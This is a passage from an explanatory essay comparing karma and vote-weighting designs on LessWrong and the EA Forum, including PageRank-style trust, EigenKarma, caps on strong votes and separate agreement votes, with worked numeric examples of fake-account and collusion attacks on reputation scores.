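| All three equally | 35 | 30 | 36 |

The votes are the same in every row. Ben ranks above Cleo if the calculation starts with Ana, but below her if it starts with all three equally.

An equal start is easy to exploit, even though it sounds fairest. *Reputation systems supporting negative attestation are very tricky* calls PageRank the first published trust measure that resists attack, but warns that a uniform starting distribution can leave it open to spam. If Cleo creates seven fake accounts that upvote only her, and all ten accounts start equally, she and her fakes get 66 of the 100 points, up from her 36 before. If all the trust starts with Ana, the fake accounts get nothing and Cleo stays at 19. One commenter on the 2017 plan therefore urged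 the team to start from a few named accounts, and to stop pursuing fairness if that seemed unfair.

*Dynamic Karma and Static Karma* proposed something similar, in which trust starts from the moderators and a separate number measures the quality of a person's writing. In the discussion, someone worried about a group who wrote extremely good posts that the moderators disliked. Someone replied that if the moderators and everyone they like dislike a group's posts, that group more or less fits the definition of spammers. This reply assumes that the moderators have good taste, so it won't reassure anyone who thinks the site already entrenches its early users.

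Aaronson gives a starker example of the same problem, an imagined society in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind among themselves and cruel in return. His calculation rates the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. On a forum where trust starts with members of the majority, a minority they never upvote would get no trust.

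### Collusion, and why LessWrong kept the simpler rule

One critic of the 2017 plan said it would fail because people could game it by colluding, which communities are very good at. Someone replied that PageRank had made Google's search far better than its competitors', and that LessWrong could adjust its method as people attacked it, as Google did. They added that LessWrong had fewer resources than Google, but also fewer attackers, who had less to gain.

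The reply is reasonable, but collusion by someone who already has some trust is harder to stop than fake accounts. Suppose trust starts with Ana. Cleo stops upvoting Ana and upvotes only a new friend, Dan, who upvotes only Cleo. Cleo's trust rises slightly, from 19 to 21, and Dan gets 10, so together they hold 31 points. Moderators could notice a pair like this fairly easily, but a group of twenty people who upvote one another would be harder to judge, because they might simply have similar tastes.

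One of Habryka's colleagues on the rebuild doubted that the method was worth the effort. This colleague thought that having votes brought a huge benefit, simple weights added a small one, and complicated weights added little more. They expected karma under the two systems to correlate at 0.8 or higher, and probably above 0.95. Nobody had checked this against real votes, but it was a sensible reason to build other features first.

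PageRank also cannot represent distrust, so LessWrong would have needed either a separate rule for downvotes or a different method.

### A trust graph for each reader

Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the alignment community, had a working prototype of EigenKarma by early 2023. EigenKarma calculates trust separately for each reader, starting from that reader's own upvotes, and has no global karma. Ana would therefore see the trust values in the first row of the table, and Cleo would see those in the third. Upvotes from people a reader doesn't trust don't raise an author's standing with that reader, however many there are.

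This helps minorities more than a single ranking does, because their members would see one another's work ranked highly. It also makes social bubbles more likely, since readers mostly see what their friends and their friends' friends like. A newcomer whom nobody has upvoted can't reach anyone through the filter. And without a public total, users can't easily tell what the whole community is paying attention to. A defender of the system suggested that a forum could solve this by showing everyone the feed as its moderators would see it, but then the forum would again have to decide whose trust comes first.

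The system also raises a privacy problem, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see something close to that person's trust graph. One of the people working on the system said it would therefore have to be voluntary and would probably leave out negative votes.

The volunteers tested the prototype in a few communities through a website and a bot for Discord, a chat service. The lead developer wanted $75,000 to work on it full-time for a year. Someone who had hoped to improve it described it later as basically abandoned, so it never had a serious trial on a large forum.

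### Capping strong votes

In 2018 a tester proposed capping strong votes at about 5 points. They were uneasy that others could guess who had cast a very large vote, and said that having so much voting power felt like a disadvantage because it made them reluctant to use it.

In May 2026 only one user had a 13-point vote, so if a comment's score rose by 13 points while its vote count rose by one, anyone who had seen the karma list could identify the voter. With a 5-point cap, everyone with at least 500 karma would have the same strong vote. In 2022 at least 290 accounts had that much karma, so readers could infer very little about who cast a 5-point vote.

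A developer suggested hiding large votes by randomly adding or subtracting a few points from each score. The tester thought this would help less than a cap and take a lot of work to build and explain.

A cap would also weaken established users. The top 50 could add at most 250 points to a post, instead of 486. In the earlier example of two groups with rival favourites, the ten established users would lose 50 to 90, instead of tying, if everyone voted strongly.

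But the same cap would make it harder for regular users to lower the score of a popular, poor post. In the earlier example of 300 newcomers outvoted by 40 regulars, the post would end at +100 instead of −20. The developers didn't adopt the cap.

A lower maximum vote strength might lead some people to use strong votes more. One commenter on *Revisiting the karma system* thought that votes of 6 or 7 points made it unclear who was behind a score. They said they never used their strong upvote but would if it were worth 3 to 5 points.

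### Limiting how often strong votes count

Other proposals discourage overuse of strong votes without changing the maximum. *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* considers clearer norms about when to use strong votes, instead of changing them. A LessWrong user suggested making strong votes weaker for people who use them constantly and stronger for people who rarely do. Habryka worried that users would then hoard them, like players who finish a video game with their potions unused. The effect of any one vote would also be harder to predict.

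Another suggestion was to require a short private message with each strong vote. This would slow voters down and give authors more useful feedback than a number. The developers liked the idea but wanted to try the simpler version first.

A participant in the EA Forum's 2025 poll proposed that at most a third of the votes on each side count as strong when the site decides whether to hide something. In the earlier example, strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 outweighed nine normal upvotes and left a comment at −6. Under the proposal, only the 9-point downvote would keep its full strength and the other two would count for 2 points each, so the total would be 18 − 13 = +5 and the comment would stay visible. This is a well-targeted fix because it stops a small group from hiding a comment and leaves everyone's votes unchanged in ordinary use, but it would make the rules harder to explain.

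### Votes of adjustable size

Before LessWrong introduced strong votes, a commenter on *Upvote downvote amounts* wanted to be able to vote at less than full strength, especially when downvoting, because taking 4 points off a comment felt like "a huge slap in the face". They suggested a default downvote of 1 point, or half the voter's full strength.

The normal vote now largely has this effect. Under the base-5 rule, a user needed 625 karma to cast a 4-point vote. Today, a user with 625 karma has a normal vote worth 1 point and a strong vote worth 5. But the gap between normal and strong votes still widens as a user's karma grows.

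Letting people choose any vote strength up to their maximum would fill the gap. In 2018 the developers objected that this would take too much effort from voters and didn't fit their hope of moving towards EigenKarma. The EigenKarma objection matters little now because LessWrong kept its simpler system, but effort is still a good objection. Dividing up a budget of points, as voters do in the annual review, is manageable once a year but would be tiresome for every comment.

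Adjustable votes also wouldn't restrain anyone who wants as much influence as possible, since that person would always choose the maximum.

### Weighting by average reception

A commenter on *Revisiting the karma system* proposed basing vote strength partly on a user's total karma divided by the number of votes they have received. Dividing by votes instead of comments means nobody loses influence for commenting in a thread that few people read.

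The table illustrates the effect with invented vote counts for the frequent commenter and the occasional essayist from the discussion of entrenchment. The last column adds 50 imaginary votes worth 1.5 points each to everyone's record, a standard way to keep the average from depending too heavily on a few real votes.

| Author | Karma | Votes received | Average per vote | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
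| Frequent commenter | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Occasional essayist | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| Newcomer with one comment | 9 | 1 | 9.00 | 1.65 |

The commenter has more than three times the essayist's total karma, but the essayist's average is more than twice the commenter's. The raw average ranks the newcomer first because of a single 9-point upvote. The adjustment corrects this, and the proposal included a correction of this kind.

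The average is also flawed because it depends on who votes. An author who gets 100 normal upvotes from newcomers averages 1 point, less than the frequent commenter, even if nobody disliked anything they wrote. Authors popular with established users would average much more, so this rule could favour the same group as the current one.

Critics in the discussion also expected people to take fewer risks, or to write for a few devoted supporters who would give strong upvotes. The proposer thought a little more caution might improve the forum and wanted the average to be only one factor alongside total karma.

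A related idea is to discount repeated upvotes from the same person. Two people who upvote each other throughout a 15-comment exchange can gain a lot of karma, though four upvotes from outsiders might be better evidence that the exchange was worth reading. In 2025 an EA Forum user suggested counting each upvoter and downvoter only once when setting vote strength, which would stop factions from gaining power by upvoting their own members. The benefit would probably be modest on LessWrong, where the slow growth of vote strength already limits this effect. A discount would also hurt people who write on specialist subjects, because they depend on the same few readers for upvotes.

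### Scores that average votes

A developer suggested in 2018 that the site could make scores closer to an average of the votes than to their sum, and hide them until a reader had voted. A late comment with eight readers could then score as well as an early one with eighty, and earlier votes would influence voters less. The developer thought this might be a good system but a pretty big change.

Small samples are again a problem. A comment with one 10-point upvote averages 10 points per vote, while a comment with 60 upvotes totalling 100 points averages only 1.67. Adding 20 imaginary 1-point votes to each changes the averages to 30/21 ≈ 1.43 and 120/80 = 1.5, which puts the widely liked comment slightly ahead.

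Averaged scores would help prolific users unless the site also changed how it calculates karma. The frequent commenter's typical comment would score about 1.25 instead of 2, and the essayist's typical post about 3 instead of 150. If karma were still the sum of those scores, the commenter's 5,000 comments would earn 6,250 karma and the essayist's 20 posts would earn 60. On LessWrong's scale, the commenter's strong vote would drop from 9 points to 8, and the essayist's from 7 to 2.

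Hiding scores also has a drawback, because many readers use them to decide what to read. The site could still sort comments by score without showing the numbers, as one user suggested in 2017.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

LessWrong tried agreement votes on more than 15 threads before adding them to all new comment threads in 2022. These votes affect neither karma nor the order of comments. The EA Forum adopted them about two months later.

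Reactions to the separate agreement vote seem mostly favourable. Several users said it let them reward good arguments for conclusions they rejected. Others disliked having to make two judgements about every comment. One user couldn't tell what readers meant by scores of +8 for quality and −9 for agreement, and found the numbers so discouraging that they considered commenting less. They wanted a single control that recorded both opinions with one click. Another user pointed out that this design would allow only nine responses, while the two separate votes allow 25.

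Agreement votes carry the same karma weights as ordinary votes. One LessWrong user was baffled to see a comment at −10 for agreement after a single vote. If ten newcomers agree with a claim and one user with 25,000 karma strongly disagrees, the total is 0, which looks like an even split. GreaterWrong, the alternative interface, avoids this by showing how many people agreed and how many disagreed. An EA Forum user proposed testing agreement votes that always count for 1 point. The argument for this is strong, because readers can learn little about how many people agree from a total that counts some people ten times as much as others.

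The new agreement vote doesn't change who controls visibility, since a user with 25,000 karma can still take 10 points off a comment's ordinary score because they disagree with it. One user noted that people who vote this way have little incentive to stop, because agreement votes do nothing except show agreement or disagreement.
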